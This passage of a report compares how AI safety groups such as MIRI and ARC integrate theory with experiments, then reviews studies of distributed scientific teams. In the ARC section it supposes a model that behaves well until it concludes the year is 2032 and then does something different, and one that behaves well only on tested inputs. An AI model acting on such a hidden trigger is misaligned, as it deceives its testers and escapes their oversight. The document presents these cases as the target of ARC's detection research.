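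Closer contact may have helped MIRI decide to stop its 2017 research programme. During the pandemic, many of its researchers lived and worked together in rural areas. They felt they got answers sooner, ran experiments more relevant to their disagreements and changed direction more often. MIRI called the move away from the 2017 programme its biggest such change of direction. These are only impressions, but they suggest that sharing an employer and an office in Berkeley had not given the researchers enough contact.

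The 2020 publications that MIRI found most interesting were theoretical. Scott Garrabrant developed a new way to describe agents, and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed a theory of reasoning for when none of the reasoner's hypotheses is true. MIRI warned that its public work was not representative of the rest, so these successes are little evidence of how the engineers were doing.

### What ARC wants to estimate

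Paul Christiano founded ARC in 2021, according to *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account. ARC wants to work out what a neural network will do from its structure, without relying on a sample of its behaviour. Jacob Hilton of ARC gave an example in a 2025 talk, *Low probability estimation*. A model might behave well until it concludes that the year is 2032, then do something completely different. Testers would have to invent documents that convinced it of the date, but someone who could analyse its internals might find the trigger directly.

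ARC's *Competing with sampling* shows how much structure can help in estimating the chance of a rare catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance, so the chance of all three is 10⁻¹⁸. Running the model until a catastrophe occurred would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each separately with about three million runs in total.

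This reasoning depends on the conditions being independent. In 2022 Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed treating quantities as independent until somebody points out a reason they are not. Christiano's group hoped to turn this *presumption of independence* into algorithms that could analyse a whole network.

### The rare-word experiment

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried the idea on transformers with one, two and four layers. Gabriel Wu was visiting ARC at the time. They asked how often the model would rank a particular word or word fragment as the most likely to come next, using this event in place of a catastrophe.

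The inputs came from eight simple sources, such as random English words or fragments of Python code, with each word drawn independently. For each model and source, Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, then picked 256 target words with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would almost never produce the target. They developed the methods on four sources and kept the other four for the final test, to avoid tailoring the methods to it.

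Two of the methods used *importance sampling*, which draws inputs that are more likely to produce the target and then corrects for this bias. Suppose the true probability is one in ten million, and sampling from a new set of inputs raises the rate to one in a hundred by making every successful input 100,000 times more common. About 655 of the 65,536 runs would then produce the target. Counting each as 1/100,000 of a success gives an estimate of about one in ten million.

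The method closest to ARC's theory, *quadratic logit decomposition*, splits the network's final internal activity into two parts and treats them as independent. It can combine the first part from any run with the second part from any other, which turns 65,536 real runs into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. If the target needs an unusual value of each part, and each value occurs once in 10,000 runs, a real run would have both only once in 100 million. But the sample should contain six or seven runs with each unusual value, which combine into about 43 artificial successes. Dividing 43 by 4.3 billion gives the right probability, one in 100 million.

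The results were clear:

| Method | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, word by word | Adjusts how often each input word appears | Better of the top two on smaller models |
| Importance sampling by random walk | Changes one word at a time, allowing for interactions | Better of the top two on larger models |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | Recombines parts of different runs | Third |
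| Gaussian fit | Fits a bell curve to the target's score relative to the highest score | Barely better than a constant guess |

ARC's own approach had thus lost to methods that search for inputs, although it still beat ordinary sampling.

### What the defeat changed

An earlier failure had already shaped the losing method. Hilton said the team first tried to model the network's scores with a bell curve, which described typical values well but not the extreme ones that matter for rare events. The useful part of that attempt was splitting the activity in two. Here an experiment did change a theoretical assumption, though only within one method.

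ARC kept its larger aim even though its methods lost to importance sampling, and Wu and Hilton gave two reasons. First, importance sampling needs to find an input that triggers the event. If a model computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that nobody can feasibly reverse, finding an input that produces a given code is infeasible, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Second, developers who use importance sampling to reduce a risk would be training on the bad examples it finds, which they can already do, whereas ARC's approach might offer a new way to make rare failures less likely.

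Both reasons are sound, but they also mean that the experiment could have provided little evidence against the theory. The models were small and easy to search, and the method used only the last layer. Hilton said the methods ARC hopes for would make much more use of the layers in between. So although a win would have been encouraging, the method's simplicity could always explain a loss.

The ranking may be unreliable. Wu and Hilton's scoring formula can't handle an estimate of zero, which many methods often gave, so they adjusted the estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. Parulekar and Liu introduced a score that accepts zeros in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) and repeated the comparison at Johns Hopkins University. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest words, and quadratic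 logit decomposition tended to overestimate probabilities.

Wu and Hilton's scoring formula penalizes an estimate 6.7 points for being ten times too low, but only 1.4 for being ten times too high. Parulekar and Liu's new method, which also works on the network's internal activity, had the best score on two of the three models when the formula treated the two kinds of error about equally. When the formula penalized underestimates much more, quadratic logit decomposition beat it. ARC's approach may therefore have been more competitive in 2024 than it seemed.

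Parulekar and Liu could make this correction because ARC had published its method and code. MIRI's engineers may have made similar choices about how to score an experiment, but no outsider could question those choices.

### A smaller problem and a better test

In 2025 ARC set a more definite goal, to match random sampling at estimating a network's average output. With N samples, the squared error of sampling is on average the variance of the output divided by N. ARC's conjecture, which it calls the *matching sampling principle*, is that for any type of network, some algorithm given a short explanation of the network's structure can use that structure to do at least as well in about the same time. In the first version, the explanation could have just stated the answer, so ARC changed the principle to require good estimates for many randomly chosen questions.

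The algorithm must also be *mechanistic*, a word ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it may never assume that behaviour it hasn't examined resembles behaviour it has. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, of which there are about a million, and outputs 1 on all 100 that someone tries. A sampler would estimate an average output of 1. A mechanistic algorithm that started from a guess of zero and had no explanation for the 1s would estimate only about 0.0001. This is a sensible precaution with a network that might behave well only on the inputs people test, though it seems perverse for an ordinary one.

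ARC began with networks whose parameters are random, as they are before training. A basic unit in these networks outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If the input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.006. In later layers the inputs no longer follow an exact bell curve, so ARC's algorithm calculates each layer's averages, covariances and more complicated measures of joint variation from those of the layer before.

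ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports results for networks with four hidden layers of 256 units. The best versions of the algorithm were more accurate than sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations, and this held as that number varied over a ten-million-fold range. Some versions matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth as many operations. The algorithm could sometimes estimate probabilities 100 times too small for sampling to detect, with an error of less than 30%. However, it often took longer to run than sampling because ARC had not tried to optimize it for real hardware.

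The basic algorithm dates from 2022, but ARC discovered several details essential to its accuracy only after deciding to compete with sampling. This is better evidence of integration than the rare-word experiment, because the theorists had to improve their own method to meet a measurable standard. The proofs and the experiments also appear in the same paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026).

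### ARC's outside help

ARC has mostly hired theorists. In an earlier recruitment round, it sought researchers with a theoretical background. That round was on hold from January 2024, but ARC was recruiting again when it announced its progress on sampling in 2025. Mike Winer, one of the collaborators on the random-network paper, was a postdoctoral researcher in physics in late 2025.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), presumably by Winer, describes the sampling problems as easy to divide among academics. One academic could extend the algorithm to transformers, another could study abstract computers, and a physicist could try a problem from condensed matter. Each would already know the relevant mathematics, and ARC could compare the result with sampling. The work on realistic inputs, such as what people type into a chatbot, still requires too much knowledge of ARC's ideas to divide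 up this way.

ARC has tried a contest for its engineering work. With the competition platform AIcrowd, it invited anyone to improve its algorithms for random networks and offered at least $100,000 in total prizes in the later rounds. That is less than the Center for AI Safety offers a research engineer per year. A contest suits this problem because a better algorithm is easy to recognise. It would have been useless to MIRI, which had no public problem to set.

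### What separates the two cases

MIRI tried to replace the foundations of machine learning, and might have needed many years to find out whether the new ones worked. ARC instead tried to predict rare words, and later the average output of a random network. In these experiments, anyone with enough computer time could find the right answer by sampling.

ARC took almost two years to get from its paper on the presumption of independence to the rare-word experiment, even though its staff shared an employer. Murfet and the founders of Timaeus took about seven months to test their agenda on transformers. The comparison is rough, since the 2022 paper was about mathematical reasoning in general and not only about networks. After ARC turned to random networks in 2025, it had an experimental result within a few months. Its staff had shared an employer all along, so the smaller problem and the clear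 standard better explain the change.

Some of ARC's theorists ran experiments themselves. Wu built and tested the rare-word methods with Hilton, and he wrote an undergraduate thesis on the kind of estimator ARC wants. He could tell whether a bad result came from the code or from the assumption of independence without asking a colleague. It is unclear from MIRI's updates how much of the programming its theorists did. Soares credited several of them with originating the ideas, but a theorist who reads an engineer's report of a failure learns less from it than one who watched the program fail.

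A different weakness of ARC's approach is that its theory and experiments can stay close to each other while both remain far from the AI systems that matter. A random network has learned nothing, so it can't contain a hidden dangerous plan. Training creates the kind of structure that ARC's current algorithm is likely to miss, and ARC has made only partial progress on networks with one trained layer. ARC hopes a second algorithm could record this structure as it forms during training. *A Mike's-Eye View* concedes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

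## What studies of scientific teams have found

A handful of alignment groups is too few to show how much a team loses by working across two employers. Researchers who study science have compared hundreds, and sometimes millions, of teams in other fields. Large samples average out some of the other differences between teams, but researchers then have to judge each team's work by crude measures such as citations or the team's own reports.

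### Projects that span several universities

Jonathon Cummings and Sara Kiesler studied 62 collaborations that the US National Science Foundation supported in 1998 and 1999. According to their abstract, reprinted in NESCent's *Selected Papers on The Science of Science*, projects with leaders from more disciplines reported as many good outcomes as those with leaders from fewer. Projects with leaders from more universities were less well coordinated and reported fewer good outcomes. The finding about disciplines is mildly encouraging for a mathematician who works with an engineer.

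The data can't easily separate the harm of distance from that of having two employers, because different universities are usually in different places. Cummings and Kiesler blamed geographic dispersion in an earlier version of the paper, *Coordination and Success in Multidisciplinary Scientific Collaborations* (2003), but referred to multi-university projects in the later abstract.

In a larger study, *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, Cummings and Kiesler (2007) examined 491 projects and counted outcomes such as new knowledge, new tools and trained students. Projects did better when the investigators divided responsibility for tasks and shared knowledge. Projects with more universities did less of both and had fewer outcomes. A mediation analysis, which estimates how much a third variable accounts for the link between two others, suggested that poor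 coordination explained why these projects had fewer outcomes.

If that is right, a team split across universities should do about as well as a single department if it coordinates equally well. But nobody assigned projects to one university or several, and ambitious projects may need more partners and also fail more often. It is also unclear whether coordination leads to success or results from it, because a project that is going well gives its members more knowledge to pass on. Bringing distant researchers together in person reduced the loss only slightly in the study of 62 projects.

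Cummings's later slides, *Collaborative Dynamics of Distributed Science Teams* (2010), link distance to less informal talk, more delays and more misunderstandings. They also list, as work in progress, ways that institutions differ: which journals count, who gets credit as an author and what earns promotion. A university and a nonprofit differ at least as much on these points as two universities do, but all the partners that Cummings and Kiesler counted were universities.

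### Distance and disruption

Lin, Frey and Wu (2022), in *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, compared about 20 million papers published between 1960 and 2020. They called a team onsite if all its members worked in the same city, and remote otherwise. For each paper they calculated a *disruption score*, which uses citations to estimate whether the paper replaced earlier work or built on it:

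D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

Here i is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, j is the number that cite both, and k is the number that cite only the references. If six later papers cite only the paper, three cite both and eleven cite only its references, D is (6 − 3)/20, or 0.15. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96. The 2001 paper on the human genome, which Watson also co-authored, scores −0.017.

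Lin and colleagues counted any paper with a score above zero as disruptive. By this standard, 28% of papers were disruptive when the team members were all in the same city, compared with 22% when they were on average more than 600 kilometres apart. But remote teams also tend to be larger and more recent, and they attract different people. Most of the gap disappeared as Lin and colleagues allowed for more of these differences.

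| Differences allowed for | Gap in the chance of a disruptive paper |
|---|---|
| None | 4.8 percentage points |
| Team size | 3.8 |
| Also whether the paper appeared after 2000 | 2.6 |
| Also field | 2.6 |
| Also the individual authors | 1.5 |
| Also career age, mix of disciplines and strength of ties | 0.9 |

The last comparison uses fewer records, so the added controls may not account for all of the final drop. The remaining gap is 0.9 percentage points, with onsite teams at 20.4% and remote teams at 19.5%. If distance caused all of it, a remote group that writes five papers a year would produce about one fewer disruptive paper every 22 years.

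Lin and colleagues also measured how often papers introduced a new scientific concept, which doesn't depend on citations. Onsite teams did this in 0.40% of papers and remote teams in 0.32%. This supports the main result, but the figures aren't adjusted for other differences between the teams.

### Why the disruption score is in doubt

The score depends on how many references a paper has. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) points out that reference lists have become several times longer over the past half-century. Suppose the paper with a score of 0.15 had also cited a popular textbook, and two of the six papers counted in i also cite that textbook. Then i falls to 4, j rises to 5, and the score becomes negative, although the paper's findings are the same.

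Reference lists grew longer over the same decades that teams spread out, so distance and disruption would be correlated even if distance did no harm. Lin and colleagues' main control for time only separates papers from before and after 2000, which leaves 40 years of change within the earlier group. Some of the last 0.9 points may therefore come from changes in citation habits.

Missing data can have a similar effect. If a database wrongly lists no references for a paper, the paper gets the maximum score as soon as anyone cites it. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, checked a random sample of such papers and found that 93% did have references. They were criticising a different study, which claimed that science as a whole was becoming less disruptive, but one of their databases derives from the source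 Lin and colleagues used. The fault is more common in older records, and older teams more often worked in one city, so any faulty records that remained in Lin and colleagues' sample would make onsite teams look better.

Results also depend on statistical choices. In *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, Leibel and Bornmann (2025) tested the related claim that small teams are more disruptive than large ones. They ran the analysis in 320 ways, varying choices such as the exact disruption score, the years of citations and the controls. Large teams were significantly less disruptive in 222 versions and significantly more disruptive in 38. Of the 60 versions they considered most defensible, 58 favoured small teams, but even the largest effect was less than 2% of a standard deviation for each extra member. An effect that small gives an alignment group little reason to worry that hiring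 another engineer will make its papers less original.

The disruption score also favors the wrong work for theorists who collaborate with engineers, because an experiment scores lower when later papers cite it together with the theory it tested. In 1995 an experiment produced a state of matter that Bose and Einstein had predicted 70 years earlier. The experiment led to a Nobel Prize, but its disruption score is low because later papers also cite the theory. A good experimental test of singular learning theory would cite Watanabe, and so would most papers that followed it. Experiments that are more closely integrated with theory would probably look less disruptive.

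### When a team splits between institutions

Lin and colleagues' definition counts a team split between a university and a nonprofit in the same city as onsite. *Disrupting Science* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) is more relevant to teams with two employers, because it classes a team as distributed if any member belonged to a different institution. The study covered almost 13 million teams from 1961 to 2020 and counted a team's work in a given year as disruptive if its average score was in the top 10%.

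Chen and colleagues found that distributed teams were two percentage points less likely to do disruptive work than teams at one institution, whose rate was about 11%. When they compared the same group of authors before and after some of them changed institution, the difference shrank to 0.6 points, or about 6% of the usual rate. The group's papers also received 6% fewer citations after its members were split between institutions. The drop in disruptive work was at least as large when they looked only at fields such as computer science, mathematics and engineering.

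The difference was negative until 2010, close to zero in the following years and slightly positive after 2015. Chen and colleagues attribute the change to better tools for remote work, such as video calls and shared documents, and they found a smaller loss where the authors' countries had more broadband. This would be good news for alignment partnerships, which all began after 2015.

The reversal may not be real. A paper from after 2015 had at most about five years to collect citations, and Leibel and Bornmann rejected five-year windows because a score can take more than ten years to settle. Chen and colleagues removed much of this problem by comparing papers from the same field and year, but some of it remains if other researchers take longer to recognise work by one kind of team.

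Weaker evidence from the pandemic suggests the opposite. In *The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact*, Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues (2025) tracked 1.6 million preprints, which are papers that researchers post online, often before peer review. After 2020, co-authors were further apart, and preprints on subjects other than COVID-19 received fewer citations in their first year. Venturini and colleagues suspect that researchers had fewer chance conversations. But the pandemic affected nearly everyone at once, so there was no comparison group. Lin and colleagues had also found that citations over five years rise with the distance between co-authors.

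Distance still affects whom researchers choose to work with, despite better communication tools. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026) reports that distance has generally become a stronger barrier to international collaboration over time, most of all in the physical sciences, but that it has a much smaller effect on whom researchers cite. Theorists may therefore read and cite distant engineers' work without ever working with them.

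### Who has the ideas and who runs the experiments

Lin and colleagues' data on roles are more useful here than their disruption scores. Lin and colleagues collected almost 90,000 statements of who did what from papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and *PLOS ONE*, and found 21,373 scientists who had worked in both onsite and remote teams. These scientists helped to conceive the research in 63% of their onsite papers and 51% of their remote ones. They helped with writing in 60% of onsite papers and 49% of remote ones, and with data analysis in 58% and 50%. They helped to perform experiments about equally often, in 42% and 43%.

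Among about 15,000 pairs of scientists who had worked together both onsite and remotely, the chance that both helped to conceive a paper also fell, from 33.5% onsite to 28.3% remotely. The gap between onsite and remote teams was wider when the two scientists differed in status. In remote teams, the chance was 33% for two authors with similar citation counts but 23% when one had 10,000 times as many citations as the other. In onsite teams, it was about 34% regardless of the difference.

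A research engineer with few publications who works online with a well-known professor is in much the same position as the junior author in these pairs. The engineer risks running experiments without helping to choose them.

Distance may not be the cause, though. Scientists often join a distant project because it needs their technical skill, and they would then do technical work wherever they were. Comparing two projects by the same pair doesn't solve this, since the second may have needed different things from them. Contribution statements are also short and self-reported, and most machine-learning researchers publish outside the four journals.

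Teams divide their labour as they grow, even when their members aren't far apart. In Lin and colleagues' data, the share of authors who helped to conceive the research fell from about 90% in teams of two to 40% in teams of ten, so the number of people who helped to conceive it rose only from about two to four. The share who performed experiments settled at about 60%. *Scientists are more specialized in larger and interdisciplinary teams* (2020), by Carolin Haeussler and Henry Sauermann, found the same tendency in 12,964 articles. The study doesn't establish that dividing the work differently would improve the results.

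Team size affects how well an author list indicates integration between theorists and engineers. One would expect a pair like Wu and Hilton to share both theory and experiments, but LawZero's paper on the Predictor has 16 authors, who almost certainly did not all work on both. Much of the difference between small and large alignment projects would exist regardless of who employed the authors.

Having different kinds of experts on a team may help only if they combine their knowledge. Specht and Crowston (2022), in *Interdisciplinary collaboration from diverse science teams can produce significant outcomes*, studied 22 scientific working groups. More diverse groups produced more papers and citations, and the benefit came from their joint work being more interdisciplinary. The result is only suggestive because the sample was small.

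### Professional engineers for academics

Universities have hired thousands of research software engineers, professional programmers who work on scientific projects. Bock, Sutherland and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding the Impact of Research Software Engineers on Scientific Software Development* that nobody has systematically investigated how these engineers affect scientific productivity.

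The best-known recent programme began in 2022, when Schmidt Futures, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, committed $40 million to software centres at the University of Washington, the University of Cambridge, Georgia Tech and Johns Hopkins. GeekWire reported that each centre would receive $2 million a year for five years. At the salaries the Center for AI Safety advertises, that would pay for ten to fourteen engineers per centre, before other costs.

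Schmidt Sciences' *Virtual Institute for Scientific Software* says access to full-time professional engineers should make research better and faster. Schmidt Sciences does not appear to have published a comparison of papers or discoveries with and without its engineers, but it is helping to fund the study by Bock and colleagues.

That study has just begun. Its early data cover three university teams whose engineers join a lab for three to 15 months, an arrangement much like the pool BERI planned for Berkeley. In most of the 26 projects examined so far, the engineers kept ordinary office hours while most of the scientists did not. Managers said engineers spent much of their effort finding out what the scientists needed. Bock and colleagues plan to study software projects before and after an engineer joins, compare them with similar projects that have no engineer, and count publications as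 well as code. The results would be much better evidence than anything available now.

Britain's Software Sustainability Institute has evaluated its work for longer, but differently. Its *Measuring and evaluating our impact* page lists a 2023 review with 12 case studies of careers, training and policy, and a 2025 evaluation of its fellowships with six anonymised stories. Like BERI's survey of its collaborators, this evidence can show how people benefited but not how much research would have happened anyway.

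In a small study, *Making Software Work Sustainable for the Academic Research Group*, Sutherland, Neang and Lee (2025) compared the two laboratories closest in size to the alignment groups, a cosmology group of about six people and an oceanography group of about 18. They followed one for five years and the other for nine, and interviewed 29 people. The cosmologists learned to test and review code themselves, and applied the strictest standards to shared software and to code that a paper depended on. The oceanographers did some of this but also brought in software specialists.

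People in both groups said that the changes made their software easier to maintain, and some of the programs had been in active development for eight to ten years. Sutherland and colleagues didn't measure whether either group produced more or better science, and two labs in different fields are a weak basis for comparison. But the cosmologists do show that a lab the size of Murfet's can maintain serious software without a separate engineering partner, if its researchers give some of their time to it.

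### Small groups that meet online

None of these studies examines AI research teams separately. Lin and colleagues left out conference papers, which is how much machine learning research is published, and papers whose authors listed more than one affiliation, as Liam Carroll did. The findings are averages over chemists, physicians and many others, and groups of five to 15 people whose theorists and engineers meet online every week may be quite different.

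University theorists and nonprofit engineers probably coordinate better than the average distributed team. If Cummings and Kiesler are right that poor coordination causes most of the loss in distributed projects, a weekly meeting where people agree on who does what and explain their results should prevent much of it. But if the engineers only report progress and the professor only comments, they divide tasks and share little knowledge, and the professor will go on choosing the experiments alone.

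Collaborators can also come to share an employer without sharing an office. When Murfet joined Timaeus, the two became one institution in Chen and colleagues' sense, but Timaeus was remote-first, so the team was as remote as before in Lin and colleagues' sense. Resolution's planned office in Berkeley would bring some of its staff together in person. Lin and colleagues' findings on roles suggest that time in the same room helps most when a team is choosing its questions, and much less once it is running experiments.

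Even good estimates of the average wouldn't show how a merger would affect one team. More than 70% of the changes that Chen and colleagues observed were teams splitting up, usually after they had published together. Former colleagues who move apart know how each other thinks, but a merger may bring together people who don't. It also changes their managers, funding and freedom to disagree. If merging reversed the average loss, it would raise a team's rate of disruptive work by about 6%. At that rate, a team that lost a month to the reorganisation would need well over a year to make up for it.
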